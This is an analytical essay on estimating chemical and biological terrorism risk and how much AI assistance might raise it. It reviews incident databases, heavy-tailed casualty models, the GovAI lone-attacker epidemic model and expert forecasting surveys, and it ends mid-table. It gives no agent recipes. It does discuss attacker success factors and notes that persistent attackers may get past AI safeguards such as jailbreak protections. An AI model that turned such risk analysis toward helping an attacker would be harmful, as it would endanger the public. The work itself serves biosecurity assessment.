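Most counts of chemical attacks come from the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of attacks by non-state groups since 1970. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 chemical incidents in it, or about seven a year. The yearly number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021. *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, Zahran and colleagues, 2019) counted 292 chemical incidents among 156,772 attacks of every kind, or 0.19%.

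Santos and colleagues report an average of seven deaths per chemical incident, though almost no incident had a death toll close to that. Incidents involving one category of chemical made up only 2.1% of the total, about six, but averaged 224 deaths each. Those six account for roughly two-thirds of all deaths, and without them the average falls to two or three.

A few events like these can make death tolls much less reliable than incident counts. Tin, Pepper and colleagues searched the same database through 2018 and found 347 chemical events with 921 deaths. Santos and colleagues' averages imply about 2,000 deaths, from fewer incidents over fewer years. The teams used different inclusion rules, and including a handful of very deadly incidents is enough to double the total.

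The best-known attacks, by Aum Shinrikyo, show what a group with money and staff can do. The cult had thousands of followers, trained scientists and enough money to build its own chemical plant. Its attacks on Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 22 people. The subway attack injured about 5,500, according to *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*. Explosives attacks in East Asia were 18 times as common as chemical ones, yet the three attacks with the most casualties were all chemical.

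Aum's failure to kill thousands despite its resources is weak evidence that other well-funded groups would fail. If such a group has probability p of killing thousands, one group's failure has probability 1 − p, so at the usual 5% significance level it rules out only values of p above 95%. Counting each of Aum's attacks separately would add little, because the same people made the same kinds of mistake in all of them. The cult's bungled releases are better evidence about where groups fail, so an analyst who gives a wealthy group a high chance of success at the release stage should explain why it would do better than Aum.

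### What no events or two events can show

Even the chemical record contains very few of the largest attacks, and there is no recorded attack that caused an epidemic. Suppose a type of catastrophe has not happened in 30 years. If such events occur independently at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of seeing none in 30 years is e^(−30r). This falls to 5% when r is about 0.1, so the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 10% a year.

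Two events in 30 years suggest a rate of about 7% a year, but the range around it is wide. At 0.8% a year, two or more events would have only a 2.5% chance, and at 24% a year, two or fewer would have the same small chance. These rates are the ends of the 95% interval. Other counts give:

| Events in 30 years | Compatible annual rates (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | up to 10% |
| 1 | 0.08% to 19% |
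| 2 | 0.8% to 24% |
| 10 | 16% to 61% |

(The first row puts the whole 5% on one side. Splitting it, as the other rows do, would raise the limit to 12%.)

As with the century without a biological catastrophe, a record with no events can refute a high estimate without confirming a low one. Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic without AI assistance. Even if the true rate were fifty times higher, the chance of no such epidemic in 30 years would still be about 10%.

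The record alone gives an upper limit of 10%, but not a best guess. Suppose an analyst starts by giving equal probability to each factor-of-ten range between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 a year. Her mean rate is 1.4% before she considers the record and 0.6% after she accounts for 30 quiet years. If her range had started at 1 in 1,000,000, her updated mean would have been 0.3%. The difference between 0.6% and 0.3% comes entirely from her opinion about how low the rate could be, which she would have to defend with something other than the record, such as a pathway model.

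### Very large attacks

An analyst can learn more about very large attacks by also using data on smaller ones. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the terrorism in the years before and after. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The September attacks killed 2,749 people in New York by the count they used, and the next largest attack killed about 500.

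The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Clauset and Woodard found that a power law fits attacks with at least ten deaths. Given that an attack kills at least ten people, the chance that it kills at least x is about:

(x/10)^(−1.4)

Under this formula, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Setting x to 2,749 gives 0.00038, or about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the chance that at least one of them would be that large is:

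1 − (1 − 0.00038)^994 ≈ 32%

This treats the power law as exactly known. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 new samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a power law to each. They repeated this with two other heavy-tailed curves, the lognormal and the stretched exponential, which eventually fall faster than a power law.

| Curve for attacks with many deaths | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
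|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |

Clauset and Woodard couldn't tell from the data which curve was right, so they reported a range of 11% to 35% rather than an average. A second database gave 53%. All of these estimates support their conclusion that 9/11 was not a freak event, but they are much weaker support for any precise probability. The problem is worse for larger attacks. The power law starting at ten deaths gives about a 1.5% chance over 40 years of an attack ten times deadlier than 9/11, but no recorded attack is anywhere near that size, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

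Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon. Chemical and biological weapons together had a 2.3% chance over the 40 years of producing an attack as deadly as 9/11, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. That is about 1 in 1,700 a year. Explosives had a 37% chance. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but there were so few of any size that the chance of one as deadly as 9/11 was small.

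The chances for the six weapon types add up to 72%. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of at least one such attack from any type at 56%, matching the formula for independent pathways. When they fitted a single curve to all the attacks, they got 35%. Dividing the same record into categories raised the estimate by more than half, so even a total based on data can depend on how the analyst groups the events.

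Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended mostly on the number of attacks. The chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The number of attacks had risen twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. If that share holds, preventing ordinary attacks also prevents catastrophic ones. It may not hold for chemical attacks, because a group able to kill thousands with chemicals could be very different from one that poisons a few people.

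### Failures that nobody recorded

Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 78% of recorded chemical attacks succeeded, meaning they caused damage. This is not the chance that someone who sets out to make a chemical weapon will succeed. They note that the record leaves out failed and undetected plots, and most plots that collapse early probably leave no public trace.

Even an attack that hurts many people can go unrecognised. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately contaminated restaurant food with bacteria, and 751 people fell ill. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a US government working draft, the authorities didn't identify it as an attack until a year later, when the commune collapsed and investigators found its laboratories.

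Failed attempts missing from a database don't necessarily make the estimated total wrong. Suppose the database lists ten attempts, one of which caused mass casualties, and another 90 failed unnoticed. The analyst will count ten attempts with a 10% success rate when there were 100 with a 1% success rate, but both calculations give one catastrophe.

The errors stop cancelling when the two numbers come from different sources. If the analyst multiplies the true figure of 100 attempts, supplied by intelligence officers, by the database's 10% success rate, the estimate is ten catastrophes instead of one. Multiplying the database's ten attempts by an expert's realistic 1% gives a tenth of a catastrophe. Models of misuse often combine a count of attempts from one source with a success rate from another, so the modeler has to check that both use the same definition of "attempt".

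Missing failures also affect estimates of uplift, even when the baseline is right, because the people AI might help most are those who now fail, and the record contains very little about them. In the same example, suppose AI assistance would turn 5% of failures into successes. With nine failures, as in the database, this would add about half a catastrophe to the original one, but with 99 it would add about five.

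### Waves of attacks

The 353 chemical incidents give a narrow interval for the average rate, but that average covers very different periods, so the interval is a poor guide to next year. If the incidents were independent and the rate was steady, the 95% interval would be about 6.1 to 7.5 a year. But a steady rate of seven a year would produce a year with 32 incidents less than once in a billion years. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that about half of all the chemical incidents in the Middle East and North Africa since 1970 happened in 2016 and 2017.

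Wars explain some of this, and imitation may too. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply to Clauset and Woodard, cites research modeling terrorism as a self-exciting process, in which each attack temporarily makes others more likely. If each attack inspires half of another on average, clusters average two attacks, and the uncertainty in a long-run count doubles.

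Clustering has a larger effect when events are few. If the second of two catastrophes in 30 years was a copy of the first, the record contains only one independent event. The range for the rate of new clusters is then 0.08% to 19% a year, and its lower end is a tenth of what it was before. But each new cluster may include more than one catastrophe. An analyst who treats the two events as independent will be too sure that the danger is real, and may also underestimate how bad a single year could be.

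The same reply gives an example of how the past can mislead. No US president had been killed in office by 1864, so a forecast based only on the record would have been zero killings over the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed in that time. This is a fair criticism of using the past average as a forecast, but a forecaster who gave a range would have done better. With no killings in 75 years, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 4% a year, or an average of 1.6 killings in 40 years. At that rate, the chance of three or more is 22%.

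### The US chemical assessment

The US government has its own estimate of the risk of chemical terrorism, but keeps the numbers secret. The Department of Homeland Security produces a Chemical Terrorism Risk Assessment using the same general method as its 2006 bioterrorism assessment. It combines the chemical and biological assessments with a third for radiological and nuclear attacks. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, says that these assessments compare the risks of different agents based on threat, vulnerability and consequence. By then, the department had produced seven of these assessments without written procedures for developing them.

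Outsiders can't compare the department's estimates with the incident record, but the public description shows which incidents such a comparison should count. The frequencies in the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* cover only successful attacks on concentrations of people in the United States, where "successful" means that the attackers released a chemical. They leave out plots that the police stopped and devices that failed. Comparing them with a worldwide count of incidents of every size would make them look much too low.

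The description also says that chemicals can harm people within minutes, which leaves little time to reduce casualties. When symptoms come later, the department found that faster detection and medical treatment could reduce the risk significantly, a finding that doesn't depend on secret numbers.

It is less clear how much difference the assessments made. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that the department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them since 2004 but used them directly in only two of the 12 response plans GAO identified. In 2024 the National Academies called for revised risk assessments because national strategy had shifted its focus from terrorist groups to competition between great powers.

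Public forecasts are easier to check against recorded rates, but only if they define the event, including its minimum death toll. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress said that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The National Academies note that the commission paid little attention to chemical weapons. The forecast was almost bound to come true if any chemical attack counts, since the database records several a year, but it was a much bolder claim if only attacks with mass casualties count.

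### What AI may change

All these incidents happened before AI systems could give an attacker much help. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of harms that haven't happened yet, and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Their mathematical model suggests that this can improve on an estimate based only on observed events. The improvement depends on the underwriters making reasonably good estimates, which would be hard for a new kind of attack because they would have little evidence to use.

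AI is most likely to help a chemical attacker where the obstacle is knowledge. But the National Academies found that starting materials and instructions were already widely available, which limits how much further information can help. AI could help more with production and release, where even Aum's trained staff had trouble, though that depends on whether its advice can replace practical skill.

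In an early warning about AI and chemistry, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that drug-discovery software proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours when they redirected it towards toxicity. The experiment showed that AI could produce candidate designs very quickly, but the researchers made none of the molecules and didn't test whether an attacker could make or use one. Past attackers also already had enough toxic chemicals to choose from.

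There is less public evidence from 2025 and 2026 about chemical attacks than about biological ones. OpenAI determined in 2026 that its newest models met its High threshold, but that threshold covered biological and chemical capabilities together, so the finding doesn't show how much the models help with chemistry alone. Righetti's 2025 model covers only epidemics. AI may also help defenders. Castro-Delgado and colleagues suggest using it for surveillance and early detection, but they don't estimate how many attacks or deaths that would prevent. Any estimate of AI's effect on chemical terrorism therefore relies mostly on judgement.

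Correcting a wrong judgement from the incident record will take a long time. Suppose chemical attacks with mass casualties happen once every 20 years on average and AI doubles the rate to once every 10. The chance of a decade with none falls from 61% to 37%, so ten years without one would favour "no change" over "doubled" by less than two to one. Small incidents are common enough to show a change sooner, but their number rose to 32 a year and fell again before 2022, without modern AI. A new rise would therefore not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

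### How chemical and biological totals differ

The total harm from a chemical attack grows very differently from that of a contagious disease, because the attack harms only the people it exposes, while the disease can spread to people far from the original release.

The averages reported by Santos and colleagues imply that chemical terrorism killed about 44 people a year worldwide from 1970 to 2015. Very large attacks would add little to this at the rates Clauset and Woodard found, since a chemical or biological attack that killed 2,749 people and had a 1 in 1,700 chance each year would add fewer than two expected deaths a year. Righetti estimates that epidemics caused by lone attackers without AI assistance account for about 2,000 expected deaths a year, roughly 45 times the chemical figure. No such epidemic has happened, and nearly all of the estimate comes from a small chance of millions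 of deaths.

Total deaths from chemical attacks depend heavily on how many attacks there are and how well they work. If AI doubled the number of attacks without changing their size, deaths would roughly double. Deaths from epidemics also depend on the number of attempts, but they depend too on whether the disease keeps spreading after its release, which is hardly an issue with chemicals.

Analysts could also detect an error in the chemical total sooner than one in the epidemic total. If an analyst predicted 70 chemical incidents a year when the true rate was about seven, they could see the error from a single year's count. If the true epidemic rate were 1.5% a year, ten times Righetti's estimate, there would still be an 86% chance of another decade without an epidemic.

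## The GovAI model of 2025: lone attackers and AI assistance

Righetti had no past cases of epidemics caused by lone attackers to count, so he estimated their risk by breaking a pathway into steps, as Bunn did for nuclear terrorism. AI companies regularly test whether their models can help with dangerous biology, and Righetti wanted to know how much a result showing that a model can help should raise the estimated risk of an attack.

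He modelled a single pathway, in which an individual, or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, makes and releases a contagious virus. He counted the result as an epidemic if it killed more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference.

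The annual risk is a product of five factors:

epidemics per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × escalation

Multiplying by a sixth factor, the deaths per epidemic, gives the expected toll. Righetti estimated the factors for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money to try. His central estimates without AI assistance are:

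| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation to an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

### Who could do it

Most of the evidence for the number of people comes from official statistics. For the PhDs, Righetti started with about 2,600 relevant American doctorates a year. He multiplied by 16 to include earlier graduates. Careers last longer than 16 years, but the field used to be smaller and old skills fade. He then multiplied by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gave about 87,000. He raised this to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources, which readers can't check. His 90% range is 40,000 to 400,000,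 a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred for the PhDs' attempt rate.

Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage. Righetti knew of no public experiment that had measured this chance, though a randomised laboratory trial has since provided some evidence.

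As a rough check, he borrowed error rates from other skilled work. If a procedure has 100 actions and a novice gets 8% of them wrong, the chance of a perfect run is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. If novices instead make mistakes as rarely as inexperienced glider pilots have accidents, the chance is as high as 85%. This range is so wide that the check excludes almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole procedure fail and that nobody tries again.

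Righetti relied more on judgement. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given novices a 0% to 5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%. He also used a larger survey from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey answers implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for PhDs, and he settled on 1% and 20%.

The estimated risk depends heavily on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots that half of the remaining attackers give up each time the length of the effort doubles, and checked this against how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. Of those who try for a month, about a third are still trying after three months and 8% after a year. But according to the survey, a STEM graduate's chance of success rises from 0.8% after three months to 7% after a year. Nearly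 two-thirds of the expected successes among STEM graduates therefore come from the few who keep trying for at least a year.

Operational success covers the steps that a laboratory test leaves out, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and carrying out the release. Righetti's comparisons again differ widely. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78%). The closest match is a database in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one (21%). He adjusted the general figure upwards because anyone who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than average, the same correction that Mueller's chain of barriers needed.

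Escalation is the product of three estimates. Righetti gave a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. Multiplying these gives 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He left out some of his reasoning because it might help an attacker, so outsiders can't examine this factor as closely as the rest.

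### How often people try

The attempt rate is the chance that a person spends at least a month of a given year trying to make an epidemic weapon. Nobody has counted such attempts, so Righetti compared them with rarer or commoner kinds of violence (reference classes):

| Reference class | Events per million people per year |
|---|---|
| People with extreme beliefs who might act on them in this way | 0.0005 |
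| Plots against US presidents | 0.0025 |
| Recorded attempts by graduates to obtain biological agents | 0.01 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 |
| Survey answers about STEM graduates | 0.1 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3 |

The highest rate is about 600 times the lowest. Righetti treated the rates for pilots and mass shootings as upper limits because he thought epidemic terrorism was at least ten times rarer than either. He treated the rate calculated from beliefs as a lower limit because some attackers have no ideology. He still had to choose a number within this very wide range.

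His choice of 0.03 for STEM graduates may depend partly on an error. In the main text, he gives the rate of presidential plots as 32 per 400 million people-years, or about 0.1 per million. In his appendix, he correctly divides the 32 plots by roughly 13 billion people-years, which gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The model's rate of 0.03 is the geometric midpoint of 0.01, the rate from recorded attempts, and the mistaken 0.1. With the correct figure, the midpoint would be 0.005, six times lower.

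The appendix also estimates the overall attempt rate at 1 in a billion per person per year, with a 90% range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The model's rate for STEM graduates is 1 in 33 million, which is 30 times the appendix's estimate and above its range.

The rate could reasonably be higher than the public record suggests, because many plots never become public. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of American plots involving one toxin was over 30 times the official count. But if the model's rates apply to everyone in the three groups, including those who would fail, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. The database Righetti used has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year, and not all of those people wanted an epidemic. The model's rates can then be right only if at least five in six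 attempts are missing from the database.

Righetti assumed that PhDs attempt attacks at ten times the rate of STEM graduates. People who work with pathogens are more likely to think of using one, and people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. The main suspect in the anthrax attacks of 2001 was an anthrax researcher. The tenfold ratio is plausible, but it is based on very few cases, and most of the baseline risk depends on it.

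### Recomputing the baseline

Righetti's summary tables label the operational row as the share of attackers who would "still be caught or otherwise stopped", but in the text and the detailed table it is the share who succeed. The results with AI assistance show that the row gives success rates. Read that way, it produces a risk of 1.1% a year, close to the reported 1.05%, whereas reading it as failure rates produces 2.7%. The baseline risk is too similar under the two readings to tell them apart, at 0.16% a year if 67%, 26% and 26% are success rates and 0.18% if they are failure rates.

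The 26% in this row also conflicts with figures elsewhere in the paper. The executive summary gives 33%, and the text says the adjustment for capable people raised the figure to 50%. At 50%, the risk with AI assistance would be about 2%. The reported totals fit 26% best.

With 67%, 26% and 26% as success rates, the risk from PhDs is:

150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12% a year

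The same multiplication gives 0.03% for STEM graduates and 0.01% for others. The total of 0.16% is close to the reported 0.15%, which has a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. PhDs account for about three quarters of this risk but only about a sixth of the people who could carry out such an attack.

Righetti puts the annual chance of an attack, whether or not an epidemic follows, at 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for others. These figures sum to 0.5%, but he reports 1% for all three groups together. The difference is not necessarily an error, because the three figures behave like medians (0.35% is the geometric midpoint of the PhDs' range of 0.02% to 6%), and medians of very uncertain quantities don't add. If the three uncertainties are lognormal and independent, the median of the total is about 0.9%, which rounds to his 1%.

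That agreement suggests his simulation treated the groups' errors as independent. But if he has misjudged how many people want to cause an epidemic, he has probably misjudged it in the same direction for all three groups. If the errors were fully shared, the median chance of an attack would be 0.5%, and the 90% range would be about 0.03% to 9%, wider than his range of 0.1% to 8%.

### What AI assistance changes

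Righetti's main scenario begins with two hypothetical test results. In a three-month randomised trial, AI assistance raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points. In a separate study, judges from the national security community rate the attack plans that STEM graduates write with AI help at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

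He then changed the inputs. Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others. The attempt rate doubles for STEM graduates and others, because more people may try something that has become easier. The results by group are:

| Group | Baseline risk per year | Share | Risk with AI per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 74% | 0.24% | 21% |
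| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 19% | 0.69% | 60% |
| Others | 0.01% | 6% | 0.21% | 18% |
| Total | 0.16% | | 1.14% | |

Righetti reports 1.05%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75%. In his simulation, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt one.

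Operational success stays the same in this scenario, even though AI now helps with planning, because Righetti reasoned that two effects roughly cancel. Better plans make each attacker more likely to succeed, but many more ordinary people now get through the laboratory stage, so those who reach the operational stage are less capable on average. The direction of both effects is clear, but he had no data showing they are the same size.

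Most of the increase comes from changes that the laboratory trial would not measure. Introducing the changes one at a time gives:

| Inputs changed so far | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' and others' laboratory success also rises | 0.69% |
| STEM graduates and others also try twice as often | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from reasonable judgements about what else would happen if AI were that helpful. So a company that ran the trial and got this result would not have measured most of the added risk.

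Even the first change may be too large. Trial participants have a reason to stay for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers would last that long. If AI helped only those attackers, a gain of ten points in the trial would be a gain of about three points among all attackers, and the first change would raise the risk to 0.26% instead of 0.47%. But early progress with AI might persuade more attackers to continue, and those who stayed longer than three months might gain more than ten points.

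The sevenfold increase also depends on the disputed attempt rate. Suppose the PhDs' rate is right but the rates for the other two groups are 30 times too high, as the appendix implies for STEM graduates. The baseline would be 0.12%, almost unchanged, because PhDs account for most of it. But the risk with AI assistance would be only 0.27%, roughly double the baseline. Better evidence about how often people without a biology PhD attempt such attacks would therefore matter more for the estimate of uplift than for the baseline.

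### Expected deaths

Righetti based his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics. The historical sources he compared mostly imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He used 2.5 million, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI assistance. These figures are lower than 0.15% of 2.5 million (3,750) and 1.05% of 2.5 million (about 26,000) because they are medians of the simulated results, as he says of the 2,000 in his sensitivity analysis. "Expected deaths" usually refers to the mean, which is much higher here. The 90% ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths a year at baseline and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI assistance. If the results are roughly lognormal, each mean is about four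 times its median, or about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year.

This matters when comparing the risk with the cost of a precaution. Righetti valued each life at $8.75 million, so his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to about $100 billion. If we use the means instead, AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year, or more than $400 billion.

In a second scenario, AI also helps discover new viruses. Righetti supposed that an expert team uses AI to produce a design that most judges on a government-appointed panel consider likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. He raised the chance of escalation from 20% to 30% and the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual risk increases only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median toll rises from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths a year. Nearly all the added harm comes from deadlier epidemics rather than more frequent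 ones. The 90% range for the toll, 4,000 to 985,000, is the widest of any of his scenarios in absolute terms.

His sensitivity analysis shows how the factors compound. The median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their attempt rate to 1 per million. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000. At baseline, few STEM graduates can make a virus and very few want to, so removing one obstacle leaves the other in place. Testing one input at a time would miss the most dangerous combination, which is plausible because an easier attack may tempt more people to try it.

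### The eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) to estimate the same factors. The experts included known sceptics as well as people more worried about the risk. Participants read a draft of his reasoning, entered their own ranges in an online version of the model, and then gave overall estimates that could differ from the model's results. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's.

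Their combined median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI assistance, both somewhat below his. Their median estimate of deaths was 2,000 a year at baseline, the same as his, and 8,000 with AI assistance, compared with his 14,000. The six experts alone expected about 350,000 people to be capable of an attack with AI assistance, roughly a third of his figure.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had seen his numbers and reasons before giving their own and may have stayed close to them. He acknowledged this anchoring but accepted it so that people would have enough information to review the model. Individuals also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For several factors, some participants' 90% ranges didn't overlap, so they couldn't both contain the true value, and at least one participant was too confident.

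The reviewers' medians also don't match what a single model would produce. Among the experts, the median risk of an epidemic tripled with AI assistance, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while the median toll rose by 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year. AI doesn't make epidemics deadlier in this scenario, so anyone who accepted its assumptions should have raised both estimates in the same proportion. The medians can differ from this pattern because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, and because the overall estimates didn't have to follow the model.

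The report's abstract and full text give different figures, so people who cite it need to check which they are quoting. Righetti's abstract on GovAI's website gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, the same as the reviewers' combined medians, and about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion. The full report's own estimates are an increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and 12,000 expected deaths or $100 billion. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any of the figures.

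### One pathway, without safeguards

Righetti suggested reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at these capability levels, because he left out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. But these omissions don't make his figure a lower bound on the risk from lone attackers, since the attempt rate alone could be 30 times too high.

He treated dependence simply so that readers could follow the model and change it. He adjusted individual factors by judgement rather than adding formal correlations. For example, he gave people who succeed in the laboratory a better chance in the operational stage. These adjustments account for differences between attackers reasonably well, but not for unknowns that affect every attacker at once.

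The most important of these may be whether any known virus design could start an epidemic. In Righetti's survey, the answers fell into two clusters, with some people nearly sure that such a design existed and others nearly sure that none did. If none does, every attacker who relies on known designs will fail, however many there are. If each year carries an independent 1.14% risk, the chance of at least one epidemic in 50 years is 44%. If instead there is a 60% chance that no design works, and the annual risk is 2.84% if one does, the average risk in the first year is the same, but the 50-year chance is about 31%. A new discovery could, however, make a suitable design available in that time.

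All the estimates with AI assistance also assume that developers add no further safeguards. Righetti mentions blocking harmful requests with filters, removing dangerous material from training data, and restricting access to the most capable systems. If safeguards denied help to a random 90% of attackers, the added risk would fall from about one percentage point a year to 0.1 points. But persistent attackers are the most likely both to get past safeguards and to succeed in the laboratory, so blocking 90% of attackers would probably remove less than 90% of the added risk.

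## Expert forecasts and a laboratory trial: estimating what AI adds

Righetti reached his total by multiplying factors, some of which he took from a survey by Williams and colleagues that the Forecasting Research Institute ran. The survey's participants, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, also estimated a total directly: the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

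Respondents then estimated the same risk in 13 scenarios in which AI reached some level of performance by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert forecast for that scenario was 1.5%, and forecasts rose by about as much in a few others.

These increases can't be added together, because an AI system that passes one of the tests will probably pass several others. A conditional forecast also reflects more than the capability's direct effect. Someone who imagines AI matching top virologists by 2026 will infer that AI is improving quickly in general, and may raise the forecast for that reason too.

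Williams and colleagues report that the median respondent expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. But when the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also passed a second of the 13 thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, these answers mean that the forecast should now be 1.5%, because the capability has arrived. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives can't think its arrival more than 20% likely, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%.

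A later panel gave a much lower number. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put nearly the same question to 77 forecasters some months after the o3 result, and the median was again 0.3%. Their definition was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so it can't explain the lower figure. The panels had different members, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the test. Others may have decided that doing well on it mattered less than the first panel had assumed.

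Williams and colleagues also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their most capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and major economies required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. By these estimates, the safeguards together would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. The lower figure doesn't account for the chance that some developers or governments never adopt them.

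### One in five, but of what?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a second survey, produced a far higher number. Its organisers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind in which they had expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

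On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and other deliberate mass harm. They gave a 12% chance if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year, or roughly 15 times the 0.3% from the other survey.

Most of this gap could come from the definition. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, a million deaths amount to a loss of $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability because of cyberattacks alone, while thinking a biological catastrophe very unlikely.

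Press coverage can omit this distinction. Axios's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would become dangerously capable with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", but left out the financial threshold.

Estimates are much lower when the event is defined much more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defined the event as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

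| Survey | Event | Period | Forecast |
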